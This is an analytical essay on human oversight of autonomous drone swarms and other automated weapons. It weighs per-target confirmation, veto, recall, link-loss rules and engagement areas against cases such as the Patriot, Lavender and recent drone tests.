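Emergence is group behaviour that nobody programmed into any of the group's members. Hälterlein (2025), in *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, gives the example of ants, which find the shortest route to food by following one another's scent trails, although no single ant compares the routes. Armed forces want the same effect from cheap drones with simple software. Hälterlein argues that a robot swarm modelled on a natural one also has the same risks, because the behaviour that adapts well to new conditions is hard to predict.

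Testing one drone is not enough, as a made-up example shows. Suppose each drone marks an object as a target if its own camera identifies it with high confidence, or if two neighbours have already marked it. Testers show a single drone a thousand pictures and it wrongly marks ten, an apparent error rate of 1 per cent. In a swarm of 100, though, two drones that make the same mistake about a school bus can lead their neighbours to mark it, and then their neighbours' neighbours, even though every drone follows its rule exactly. The test of one drone could not have revealed this fault, because it comes from how the rule works in a group.

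Testing the whole group is better, but it can cover only a small part of what might happen. If each drone can be in one of four states, such as searching, following, attacking or returning, ten drones have about a million possible combinations, and a hundred have more than 10^60. Engineers call this the state-space explosion, and Verbruggen notes that it makes errors hard to detect and recreate. Mathematical models meant to prove how the group will behave often fail in practice, partly because designers program some randomness into each drone so that the drones don't all do the same thing at once. Engineers have tested most swarms only in simulation or in controlled laboratories. Verbruggen does not think verification is impossible in principle, and researchers are working on it.

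Some researchers also doubt that an operator could reliably abort a mission once an emergent swarm starts to misbehave. If they are right, this is a serious problem for any scheme that relies on a person stepping in.

A person's check before each attack is worth more when the group's behaviour is hard to predict, so emergence doesn't support dropping per-target approval. Without that check, a surprise in the swarm's behaviour that might otherwise just waste time or lose drones can kill people whom nobody meant to attack. Emergence is a stronger argument against premise 4, that armed forces should use such swarms anyway.

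### Orders that arrive too early

The experiment with 40 robots also shows why delaying the next command can help, an effect called neglect benevolence. When the operator ordered a new direction, each robot misread it by a random amount. Each robot then repeatedly adjusted its heading to the average of its own and its neighbours', so the errors gradually cancelled out and the group moved together. If the operator gave another order before this had finished, the robots made new errors and had to start averaging again, so even a correct order could leave the swarm more scattered than before.

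When the link was delayed, operators gave fewer direction orders, about 18 on average instead of 28, and their swarms held together better. But the operators still found fewer targets, so Walker and colleagues did not show that delay is good overall.

Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved mathematically that neglect benevolence exists in one class of systems and gave a method for calculating the best time to send a command. People can also learn to time their commands fairly well, according to Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) in *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction*, and displays that show how close the robots are to agreement can help them.

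The risk lies in orders that redirect the group, such as calling it back from a village, rather than in decisions about whether to attack a single target, such as a truck. Verbruggen warns that repeatedly telling a partly scattered swarm to regroup can scatter it further. An order to stop attacking should therefore work even when the swarm is out of formation. If the order blocks each drone's weapon, the drones can drift out of formation without attacking anyone.

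### Three patterns and who is responsible

Oktenli's July 2026 commentary for the Lieber Institute examines responsibility for group decisions and describes three patterns for combining the drones' separate readings into one action.

In the first pattern, a small group attacks only when every member's own threshold for a target has been met. Oktenli thinks responsibility is fairly easy to trace here because there is a chain of individual confirmations, and places small Ukrainian drone teams early in the war close to this pattern. In the second, a large operation succeeds if enough drones reach their targets, and the planners expect to lose many. Responsibility spreads across the whole group because no single drone's conduct shows whether the operation respected the law. In the third, one lead drone coordinates and the rest follow. The decision is easy to locate, but an enemy who deceives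 the leader deceives all the followers. An investigator would have to ask whether the person who set the leader's parameters understood what the followers would do.

The patterns are useful, but the first two conflate a threshold in a drone's software with confirmation by a person. Five drones could all classify a vehicle as a tank with 95 per cent confidence without anybody having looked at it, and the chain of confirmations would then lead only to whoever set that threshold. The early Ukrainian teams were easy to hold to account because people confirmed the targets, which they could also do under either of the other patterns.

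The second pattern mainly describes how planners measure success and gives little information about who chose the targets. If a commander approves five warships as targets and sends 100 drones in the hope that 20 get through, the operation fits the pattern, and the commander is clearly responsible for choosing all five. Responsibility becomes hard to assign when the drones also pick their targets on the way.

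Oktenli argues more convincingly that engineers and commanders determine where the human decision occurs when they design the swarm, which is why the commentary recommends that lawyers review that choice before the swarm flies. This also weakens premise 3. If designers choose when the group settles its targets, it is "too late to ask" only because of how they designed the swarm, and they could have designed it differently.

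### Holding fire when the link fails

Designers can also choose what a swarm does when it loses contact. Suppose 100 drones, each able to make one attack, lose their link after a person has approved targets for 40 of them.

| Rule when the link fails | Attacks still possible | Attacks given up |
|---|---|---|
| Stop every attack | 0 | 100 |
| Finish approved attacks, start no others | 40, all on approved targets | 60 |
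| Let the software choose new targets | 100, including 60 that nobody approved | 0 |

The United States once had a version of the middle rule in writing. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) covered "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. It required designers to ensure that such weapons on unmanned platforms would not select and attack new targets by themselves if communications were degraded or lost. The directive's replacement, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), omits this requirement. The omission may matter less than it seems to, because the new text still defines a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to attack only what an operator has selected. A weapon designed to choose its own targets after losing its link would therefore count as autonomous and would usually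 need approval from senior officials. But readers now have to infer from definitions what the 2012 directive prohibited explicitly.

Holding fire has military disadvantages. An enemy who knows about the rule can protect a target by jamming the area around it, and the attacker may lose drones that reach the area but never strike. The 60 attacks given up in the example might have stopped an advance. The 2023 directive reflects this worry when it says that minimising failures does not mean seeking the lowest possible risk "by never engaging targets". Human Rights Watch (2023) replies that never engaging may be the right answer when a weapon operates without meaningful human control or targets people.

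The middle rule lets a weapon that has lost its link finish attacking a target that a person has already chosen, as the Switchblade could, so it gives up much less than critics of per-target approval sometimes imply. But once the link is down, nobody can withdraw an approval, even when the law requires the attackers to call off the attack. A sensible version of the rule would make each approval expire, after perhaps a minute for a moving truck and much longer for a parked bomber. Shorter limits would, however, let an enemy prevent more attacks by jamming the link.

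### Settling the targets early

A force can also avoid late decisions by choosing the targets while there is still time to consult a person, but the information behind that choice then becomes outdated. In a hypothetical case from Just Security, a brigade sends a swarm against a formation of tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the swarm is allowed to hunt for individual tanks that seem to have belonged to the formation, software is matching vehicles to an old approval and could get some of them wrong. Otherwise, the attack fails unless someone reviews the new information and approves again.

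The loss of flexibility is limited because choosing targets and assigning drones to them are separate decisions. Say a person approves six tanks and sends twelve drones, two for each. If the defenders shoot down both drones meant for the third tank, the software can redirect a drone meant for another tank without asking anyone, since a person has already approved all six. The drones can keep switching among those six tanks until the last second, but they can't add a seventh.

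The drones have to wait while a person assesses the seventh tank. If the assessment takes 30 seconds and the messages another 20, a drone flying at 100 km/h covers about 1.4 kilometres. It either has to recognise the tank from that far away or fly past and come round again, which drains its battery, exposes it to fire and warns the crew. The delay may matter little for a slow drone over a quiet road, but if the target is a mobile missile launcher about to fire, it may mean losing the target.

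Premise 3 is strongest in that last kind of case, where the swarm finds a target that nobody had seen before and the chance to attack it will pass before a person can answer. Such targets exist, and some matter a great deal. But a lone drone that found the same target would have no more time to ask, so the difficulty comes from the short-lived target and not from how the group makes decisions.

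## Confirming or vetoing what the machine proposes

When a target stays within reach for at least a few seconds, a swarm's software can find it and propose an attack, leaving a person only to confirm or veto the proposal. Under confirmation, the swarm attacks a target only after a person approves it, whereas under a veto it attacks every target it proposes unless a person rejects it in time. Only confirmation is a form of per-target approval, although the operator might see the same picture, countdown and single button in either case.

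A veto appeals to armed forces because it takes less of the operator's time. In Cummings and Mitchell's simulation, delays did the least harm when operators had a veto.

### The targets nobody has time to check

Suppose a swarm proposes attacking 20 vehicles at once. The operator has 30 seconds to respond and needs 10 seconds to check each vehicle, so can check only three. The swarm will attack the other 17 if it can proceed unless vetoed, but not if it needs confirmation for each attack.

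Suppose 16 of the vehicles are military and four are civilian. The operator checks three, including one civilian vehicle, and judges all three correctly.

| Outcome | Confirmation | Veto |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles attacked | 2 | 16 |
| Civilian vehicles attacked | 0 | 3 |
| Military vehicles left alone | 14 | 0 |
| Civilian vehicles left alone | 4 | 1 |

The operator works equally hard and judges equally well under both rules. All 17 extra attacks under the veto are on vehicles that nobody checked. Seven operators could check all twenty vehicles in time, and both rules would then lead to the same 16 attacks. The choice of rule therefore matters only when operators can't check every vehicle in time, because the veto then allows attacks on the unchecked ones.

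Confirmation also has a drawback, because 14 military vehicles escape. If they are missile launchers about to fire on a city, their escape could do more harm than the loss of the three civilian vehicles. The default determines whether the risk falls on people near the proposed targets or on people whom the surviving targets will go on to attack when time runs out for the operator to decide.

Doubt has the same effect as lack of time. An operator who can't tell whether a truck is military will probably hesitate. The swarm then spares the truck if it needs confirmation to attack, but destroys it if it needs only the absence of a veto. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt, which fits confirmation much better. If the link to the operator breaks, the swarm likewise holds fire under confirmation but attacks under a veto.

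### Sharkey's levels of supervision

Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, puts the two arrangements on a scale that runs from most human control to least:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it.
4. Software selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto it.
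5. Software selects a target and attacks it with no person involved.

In the guidelines Noel Sharkey wrote as chair of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics, confirming the machine's proposal is level 3 and vetoing it is level 4. Sharkey rejects both. He considers level 1 ideal and thinks level 2 could be acceptable if the person really deliberates.

The argument rests on a distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. Automatic thinking settles on one reading of an ambiguous scene, tends to accept whatever someone suggests, and does not consider what evidence might be missing. Sharkey gives the example of a man firing a rifle, who may look hostile until the observer looks around and sees the wolf hunting his goats. Deliberate thinking could catch the mistake, but stress and hurry easily disrupt it. Sharkey also cites an experiment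 by Cummings with simulated Tomahawk missiles, in which operators who only had to approve the computer's recommendations became significantly less accurate when those recommendations were wrong.

This argument is strong against hurried confirmation but weaker against confirmation in general. An operator with ten minutes and clear pictures can deliberate about a target that software proposed. Choosing from a list isn't obviously safer, since Sharkey warns that people tend to take whatever the software ranks first. Choosing from a list of one is the same as approving a single proposed target. The levels describe who proposes the target, not how carefully the person then examines it.

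Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*, adapt Sharkey's scale and propose levels 1 and 2 as the default, with exceptions. Confirmation may be enough for targets that people already chose during planning, or in a well-structured setting where a person has confirmed that there are no civilians. A veto may be enough for weapons that defend occupied sites or vehicles, such as the Phalanx gun. But they consider swarming a strong reason for more human control, because it can make a weapon less predictable. A veto would therefore not be enough for a swarm hunting for vehicles in a town.

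### What happened with the Patriot

Air defence crews have supervised partly automatic weapons for decades. Bode and Watts (2021), in *Meaning-less Human Control*, catalogued 28 such systems and studied several cases in which crews shot down the wrong aircraft. One of the systems, the American Patriot missile system, tracks and classifies objects in the air and shows them to its crew as symbols on a screen. In automatic mode, once an operator has set it to "ready", it can fire without further human action unless the crew vetoes the launch within a few seconds.

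During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado jet that the system had classified as a missile that homes in on radars. In April, Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. The incidents killed three aircrew and were two of the system's eleven engagements in the invasion.

Sharkey presents these incidents as cases where people had little time to veto an attack. The British inquiry's account of the Tornado, which Bode and Watts quote, reads more as if the Patriot crew had to confirm the attack in a hurry. They had about a minute to decide, and launched the missile. If so, requiring human confirmation did not prevent the attack on the Tornado. The inquiry found that the Army trained its crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system".

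The crew also had few ways to check the machine's answer. The Patriot's criteria for recognising these missiles covered types found worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, which made a false match more likely. The electronic system that friendly aircraft use to identify themselves had performed badly in many exercises. The Army had become so confident in automatic mode that it reduced its crews' training and experience. The officer who made the decision about the Tornado was 22 and had just finished training.

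Since 1987, US law has allowed ballistic missile defences such as Patriot to use lethal force only by "affirmative human decision", a phrase it does not define. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army for many years, thinks the law had little effect. He thinks a force could satisfy it with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

After the incidents, new rules required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the Air Force before firing. Hawley says this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for crews to ask first. This drawback of confirmation is the best argument for a veto in defence. But Patriot was itself a defensive weapon, and its software classified a friendly jet as a missile. The exception that Amoroso and Tamburrini propose looks safest where the incoming objects are hard to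 confuse with anything that carries people.

Crews can also wrongly default to firing when they cannot get authorisation. In January 2020 an Iranian air defence crew shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752, killing all 176 people on board. The operator had about ten seconds to interpret the radar data. By Iran's account, the operator sought authorisation from superiors, could not get through because of jamming or heavy network traffic, and fired anyway. Had the operator treated the lack of a reply as a refusal, the airliner would not have been shot down.

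### Twenty seconds per name

The Patriot crews were short of time because missiles are fast. With Lavender, a system that Israel's army used in Gaza, the hurry seems to have come from the organisation. According to +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel's AI-powered warfare*, six Israeli intelligence officers told journalists that the army used Lavender to mark tens of thousands of people as suspected militants whom it could kill. Lavender is neither a swarm nor a weapon, but officers signed off on the strikes, which makes the arrangement a kind of confirmation.

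Longreads' *Lavender the AI Machine Directing Israel's Bombing Spree in Gaza* (2024) summarises the original investigation and attributes the best-known details to one source. This person said that staff often served as a "rubber stamp" and spent about "20 seconds" on each target, just to make sure it was male. +972 Magazine's later article attributes the 20 seconds to "intelligence officers" in the plural, and adds that they knew Lavender was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. It's unclear how many officers worked like this.

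The content of such a check is a bigger problem than its length. Suppose the software marks 1,000 people as targets and is wrong about 100 of them, ten of whom are women. A reviewer who checks only that each person is a man will catch those ten errors and miss the other 90, however long the check takes.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It says the system is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and does not produce a list of people the army may attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of each target's military advantage and expected civilian harm. The IDF did not say how long these examinations took.

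Both accounts could be partly true, because the IDF described its rules and the officers described how some people worked. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* suggests that if the checks were as brief as reported, the likely causes were automation bias, pressure to approve large numbers of targets, and tiredness. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think the early reports of checks lasting seconds were "likely incorrect", and that the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. On that reading, the standard officers were told to apply was a bigger problem than careless approval, because an officer who checked every name carefully against a loose standard would still have approved many wrong ones.

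### Experiments on automation bias

Accidents and leaks can't show how often people accept a machine's mistakes. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tried to measure this with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten pictured aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants then usually received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. They did so 23 per cent of the time.

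Horowitz and Kahn estimated that people with a modest background in AI changed their answers after AI advice 25 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. They think people who know a little about AI are overconfident in it, and that people learn its limits as they learn more.

These figures measure willingness to change an answer. Some of the advice was right, so changing an answer was not always an error. Participants also had good reason to listen to advice, because they had identified only about 53 per cent of the aircraft correctly in practice rounds with no time limit, barely better than chance.

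For the 2026 study, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier public sample who were of similar age and had attended university. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough to work out the right answer. Cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9 per cent of the rounds counted, and the public in 9.0 per cent, but the rounds counted include those in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for the public.

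Most people resisted most of the bad advice, and future officers did better than civilians. This is evidence against the view that people always end up pressing "approve" by reflex. It doesn't prove that West Point's training made the difference, because the cadets were already better at the task (77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 for civilians) and took the test three years after them. But the gap remained after Kahn and colleagues adjusted for practice scores and background in AI.

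They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that distrust of algorithms is the more common mistake. The 45 per cent figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer. But 236 cadets played 1,180 easier rounds and received AI advice in about 44 per cent of all rounds, which suggests roughly 520 easier rounds with advice. The published count is 516, so it seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even where the AI agreed with the participant. Many of the "rejections" may have been people keeping an answer that was already right.

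Real operators would probably do worse than the cadets. The AI in the experiment was often wrong, which gives people a reason to stay alert. Kahn and colleagues cite a review that found more automation bias when a system is consistently accurate, so an operator who has seen 200 good proposals in a row may be the least prepared to catch a bad one. Participants also gave their own answer before seeing the advice, whereas a confirmation screen would normally show the machine's proposal first. Neither experiment tested a veto, in which the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing.

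### What a real approval needs

Approving an attack is a judgement only if the person could have decided against it and stopped it. Sharkey asks for enough time to consider what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental harm the attack is likely to cause. The operator also has to be able to notice changes since the attack was planned. Ten seconds might be enough for a lone warship at sea but would not be for a van outside a market, so a single time limit for every proposal would rush the hardest cases most.

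The person also needs information independent of the machine's conclusion. A Patriot operator can't tell from a missile symbol that the object is a jet. A drone swarm operator would need at least the original picture and a view of the object's surroundings, preferably before seeing how the software classified it.

Bode and Watts add that operators must understand how the system picks targets and where it tends to fail. The US Army knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but it treated this as a software fault that it would soon fix, and didn't tell the crews. Operators who mostly watch a machine also get little practice in the judgement they will suddenly need, so training has to make up for that.

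Freedom to refuse is the easiest of these to overlook because it depends on the commander and doesn't appear on the screen. An officer who has a quota of targets, or who must justify every refusal but never an approval, isn't free to refuse. *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024) quotes Renic and Schwarz's argument that the purpose of systems like Lavender is "target expansion, not refinement". A force that buys software to attack more targets will be tempted to treat each refusal as a delay.

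A force could test how well its operators check proposals by inserting false ones, such as an ambulance labelled as a rocket launcher, into exercises and counting how many the operators catch. The refusal rate in real operations is less informative, because few refusals could mean either that the software is excellent or that operators have stopped looking.

### People make mistakes without machines

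Human judgement is also an unreliable safeguard, even when no algorithm has proposed the target. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in August 2009, twenty hours into a firefight. Intercepted radio messages indicated that the enemy was closing in. Snipers reported movement, and the machine-gun team confirmed it. Ramos authorised the team to fire, but they hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

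Ramos still wants a person to make the decision in close ground combat, and thinks AI might have helped that day by pointing out contradictions in the reports. The shooting weakens any argument for human approval that assumes the person will usually be right, though one case can't settle whether people or machines make more mistakes. The mistake happened in a familiar way, with several sources agreeing and nobody having time to look for evidence against them.

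The better argument for a human check is that it can catch the machine's errors, but this works only if the person and the machine tend to make different mistakes. If software proposes 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong, a person who examines each scene independently might catch 80 of the errors. A person who looks at the same blurred image and starts from the software's label might catch only 10, even though every attack carried out would have had human approval in both cases.

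People can also make things worse by overriding a machine that is right. In 1988, the crew of the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after coming to believe it was descending towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system showed it climbing. Kahn and colleagues write that Aegis had also correctly identified it as a civilian airliner. But according to the Pentagon investigation that Bode and Watts cite, Aegis could not determine aircraft types, so the crew's error was probably misreading the altitude rather than rejecting a correct identification.

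Confirmation limits the harm from this kind of error. If the person wrongly rejects an attack, the target is left standing, and the person can often look again. The person can kill someone by mistake only by approving an attack the machine has proposed. With a weapon like the Vincennes's missiles, a frightened crew can fire based on its own reading of the screen.

Ramos also told the commander immediately that the decision and the responsibility were Ramos's own. Confirmation keeps a person answerable in this way even when their judgement is bad, provided they had a fair chance to judge. Blaming an operator who had ten seconds to decide and was shown a misleading symbol mostly protects whoever designed the system.

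### Recall and abort

An abort order stops an attack already under way, and a recall brings the weapons back. Sharkey wants operators to have some such power in addition to the other conditions, as do Bode and Watts. On its own, the power to abort or recall is the weakest form of veto, because nothing prompts the operator to use it. A veto screen shows each target and prompts the operator to object. With only an abort button, the operator has to notice a mistake unaided, possibly among dozens of drones.

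A veto also has to arrive in time. Suppose an operator takes 15 seconds to notice that a drone is heading for an ambulance and another 10 to make sure and press the button, and the order takes 5 more to reach the drone. At 100 km/h, the drone covers more than 800 metres in those 30 seconds. If the mistake becomes visible only when the drone is closer than that to the ambulance, the order comes too late.

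Recall works much better when the reason to stop applies to the whole mission, such as a ceasefire, a surrender or the discovery that the swarm is over the wrong village. One order then covers every drone, so nobody has to find the right one. Recalling the whole swarm can also make up for some of the weakness of a veto. In the example of the twenty vehicles, an operator who finds a school bus at the first check, after ten seconds, could stop the attack while all twenty vehicles are still intact. The swarm would not hit the 16 military targets, but the operator would have good reason to distrust the other proposals.

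A veto also works only if the weapons can still be stopped. Drones that circle before attacking give an operator time to cancel the attack, but a missile in its last seconds of flight may not. The operator also needs a working communications link to send the abort order.

Designers can reverse the default so that stopping an attack does not depend on a last-minute message. The swarm would need a fresh signal every minute to keep attacking, and would hold fire if none came. An operator who lost contact or had doubts could then stop the attack by doing nothing. But an enemy could also stop it by jamming the signal, and the operator could still renew permission every minute without looking at any targets.

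## Approving an area, a time window and a number of attacks

A commander who cannot judge each target can still decide where a swarm may attack, for how long and how many times. An engagement area is a bounded space, usually with a time window, inside which a person has authorised attacks. Drones inside it need no further approval, so this form of control still works when the communications link fails or many targets appear at once. However, the person has to approve the area before knowing what the swarm will encounter there.

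### What the person decides

In a hypothetical case, a commander authorises up to four attacks on armoured vehicles between 14:00 and 14:15, in a strip of farmland two kilometres long and one kilometre wide. At 14:06 the drones find three vehicles near a barn and attack two of them.

| Question | Who settled it |
|---|---|
| Where may the swarm attack? | The commander |
| Between what times? | The commander |
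| How many times at most? | The commander |
| What kind of target? | The commander, by naming a category |
| Is this object one of that kind? | The software |
| Which vehicles, in what order and at what moment? | The software |
| Who is standing next to the vehicle at 14:06? | Nobody, unless the software checks or a person is watching |

To give this approval, the commander needs to believe that, whatever turns up in the strip during the fifteen minutes, any vehicle the software picks will be lawful to attack and no civilians will be too close to it. Someone who approves an attack on a single truck needs to believe this only about that truck.

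That belief can be well founded. If live video shows three tanks in the strip and nothing else, approving the strip is nearly the same as approving the three tanks. Approving an area that extends ten metres around one parked bomber hardly differs from approving the bomber itself. But if the area is a district of forty villages, the commander has approved little more than the mission.

Some existing weapons require the user to enter limits for each mission, while others offer a few pre-programmed modes. Kayser and Pletsch see an advantage in entering the limits each time, because the user has to think about which ones the mission needs. A preset labelled "rural, 30 minutes" would be quicker, but a tired officer could select it without thinking, just as they might press "approve" on a confirmation screen.

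### Kill boxes and defence zones

Armed forces have long divided battlefields into boxes. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition laid a grid of "kill boxes", roughly 30 miles on a side, over Kuwait and southern Iraq and assigned aircraft to a box or part of one for a set period. Crews could attack the Iraqi forces they found there without clearing every strike with other commanders. The coalition used the grid mainly to keep aircraft out of one another's way and to stop them from bombing friendly troops.

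A pilot in a kill box did not have to call headquarters before attacking, but still had to find a tank and recognise it as one. In an engagement area for an autonomous swarm, software does this instead of a person. The kill box is therefore a good precedent for drawing boundaries and setting times, but a poor one for letting software choose what to hit inside them.

Navies can also announce their zones in advance. In 1982 Britain declared a total exclusion zone with a radius of 200 nautical miles around the Falkland Islands and warned that it would regard any ship or aircraft there without permission as hostile. The warning gave neutral ships a chance to stay away, which made it more likely that a ship inside the zone was Argentine. An army can seldom announce where its swarm will search for targets, because the enemy would leave too. Without a warning, civilians have no way of knowing that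 they are driving into an engagement area.

Even a published zone does not make everything inside it a lawful target. The San Remo Manual, a 1994 restatement of the law of naval warfare by a group of experts, says that the same law applies inside a zone as outside it, and that a zone's extent and duration must not exceed what military necessity strictly requires. In peacetime, many states declare air defence identification zones, where aircraft must identify themselves. A state is likely to send fighters to inspect an aircraft that fails to do so, but the failure alone does not make the aircraft a lawful target.

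The closest existing parallel is probably the small zone around an air-defence gun such as the Phalanx. Kayser and Pletsch give several reasons why these guns have caused far less concern than newer autonomous weapons. The gun stays in one place, so its user knows roughly where it will fire. The user is beside it, notices when the surroundings change and can switch it off. The gun also fires at projectiles in the sky, which are fairly simple to define for a machine. A swarm searching for targets over farmland moves around, its user may be 50 kilometres away, and it has to tell a military truck from a farmer's. Drawing a boundary on the map gives the user some knowledge of where the swarm will strike, but it doesn't let the user see the scene or make the targets easier to identify.

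### Why the limits need one another

A limit on time alone restricts very little. In fifteen minutes, a drone flying at 100 km/h can reach any point within 25 kilometres, an area of nearly 2,000 square kilometres. A limit on area alone would let drones wait in the strip for a week, until the front had moved and the farmers had come back. Minefields work this way, and most states have banned anti-personnel mines largely because they harm civilians long after the fighting ends. If the commander approved one attack but set no limit on area or time, that attack could fall on any road on any day.

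Limits on area and time don't limit how much force the swarm uses. Say the commander expects two military trucks in the strip and sends thirty drones in case the defences are strong. A column of thirty tractors carrying refugees then drives through, and the software mistakes them for military vehicles. A cap of two attacks would keep the swarm from destroying more than two of the tractors, when it could otherwise attack all thirty.

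A cap also makes the proportionality judgement possible, because nobody can weigh the expected civilian harm of an unknown number of attacks against their military value. But a cap doesn't help the swarm select the right vehicles, so both permitted attacks could still hit tractors.

The commander needs to specify whether the cap on attacks counts targets or attempts. If one drone misses a truck and another tries again, that is one target but two attempts. Counting attempts is safer for civilians, since a bomb that misses a truck can still kill someone.

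The limits an operator sets also depend on machines that can fail. Drones that have lost contact with one another can't keep a shared count, so four of them might each carry out the last permitted attack. The simplest remedy is to send no more weapons than the number of attacks approved. A drone that has lost GPS may also be outside the approved area while its software calculates that it is inside.

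### How quickly an empty area fills

How much the time limit matters depends on how often civilians enter the strip. If civilian vehicles enter at random, one every two hours on average, the chance that none enters during a window of *t* hours is e^(−t/2).

| Length of the window | Chance that no civilian vehicle enters |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 88% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 1 hour | 61% |
| 2 hours | 37% |
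| 4 hours | 14% |

If a commander approves attacks on a strip after seeing that it is empty, it will probably stay empty for a fifteen-minute window but probably not for a four-hour one.

A larger area has a similar effect to a longer window. If the commander doubles the strip's length and width, its boundary also doubles. If traffic crosses the boundary evenly, twice as many vehicles enter, and the chance that none enters in fifteen minutes falls from 88 to 78 per cent. Real traffic mostly keeps to roads, so moving the boundary to leave out one busy road may help more than halving the area.

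Dividing a long window into short ones achieves nothing by itself. Sixteen consecutive fifteen-minute windows also have a 14 per cent chance of passing without a civilian vehicle. Shorter windows help only if the commander checks the area properly before each one and is willing to refuse approval, rather than renewing it out of habit. With these checks, a vehicle that enters goes unnoticed for fifteen minutes at most, whereas under a single four-hour approval it could go unnoticed for almost four hours.

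A vehicle that enters the area may drive through without the drones attacking it. If one in twenty such vehicles were harmed (an invented figure), the chance of harming at least one would be about 0.6 per cent in fifteen minutes and nearly 10 per cent in four hours.

The assumption that vehicles arrive independently is the weakest part of the example, because people in a war often travel together. If the vehicles came in convoys of five, with one convoy every ten hours on average, the same number would arrive in the long run. The chance that the strip stayed empty for four hours would rise to 67 per cent, but when a convoy did arrive, five vehicles would be in danger at once.

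The attack also changes the traffic. After the first explosion, families nearby may flee by car and an ambulance may drive towards the smoke, so a traffic rate measured on a quiet morning no longer applies. Commanders therefore have a good reason to authorise one or two attacks and check the area again before allowing more.

### A drone that chose its target on a Swedish test range

In September 2026 several outlets reported a test, held that January on a snow-covered range in Sweden, in which a drone chose its target within limits set by people. The drone belonged to ALMA, a BAE Systems Bofors project to build cheap autonomous attack drones, and ran software from the Swedish company Scaleout Systems. According to InternetUA's *Без втручання людей* (2026), the drone found several objects, ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable and attacked it. People had defined the mission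 and pressed the button to start it. A pilot with a working link stood by throughout but did not intervene.

Amir (2026) writes in the full headline of *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* that the drone "relied on a human-drawn map". The NATO backing is less direct than the headline suggests. 24 Канал reports that Scaleout joined DIANA, a NATO programme that supports defence start-ups, but this doesn't mean that NATO ordered the strike.

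BAE's own press release about the three-day event at Karlskoga did not mention the strike. Scaleout's *From Detection to Autonomous Action* (2026) describes a strike demonstration at Karlskoga in which no operator was involved while the drone pursued its target. But it names a different drone and lists missile launchers, radar vehicles and command vehicles as the targets, so it may describe another flight.

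In the system Scaleout describes, people set the criteria for ranking targets before the mission. The software updates the ranking during the mission and can switch to a more valuable target that comes into view. Whoever launches the drone has therefore approved a place and a ranking rule, and may not know which vehicle the drone will attack even a minute beforehand.

The test gives little evidence about the hardest part of approving an area, which is knowing who else is in it, because the organisers of a trial on a military range can know what every object is and keep the public out. The standby pilot could also have intervened over the live link, but a commander facing jamming could not count on such a link. The test involved one drone making one attack, so nobody had to work out what combined effect a dozen attacks in the same area might have.

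### Ten drones near Bakhmut

The Ukrainian case involved real soldiers, but the evidence is much weaker. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who heads the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, disclosed a one-off test in which quadcopters flew to the front line and then switched to what he called "Terminator" mode. In this mode, their software was to find and attack any target in a set area. Kokhanovskyy said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) reports that the test used ten drones and took place near Bakhmut two years before he disclosed it.

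Kokhanovskyy's company makes drones, and the evidence that the autonomous drones killed anyone is indirect. InternetUA's *Україна провела випробування* (2026) reports that human-piloted drones flew over afterwards and found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, but on an active front something else could have killed them. ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) presents the story as the manufacturer's claim, whereas Castellanos-Jankiewicz treats it as established. A Ukrainian commander also said that pilots in their own unit use only semi-autonomous systems and that people always make the key decisions.

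Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten drones a swarm, but the published descriptions mention no coordination, so they could equally well describe ten separate drones with the same instructions. The question of what the people approved is the same in both cases.

In one sense, the test had all the limits discussed above. Someone chose the area, and ten drones that each crash into a target can make at most ten attacks. The accounts give no time limit, but a small quadcopter's battery usually lasts well under an hour.

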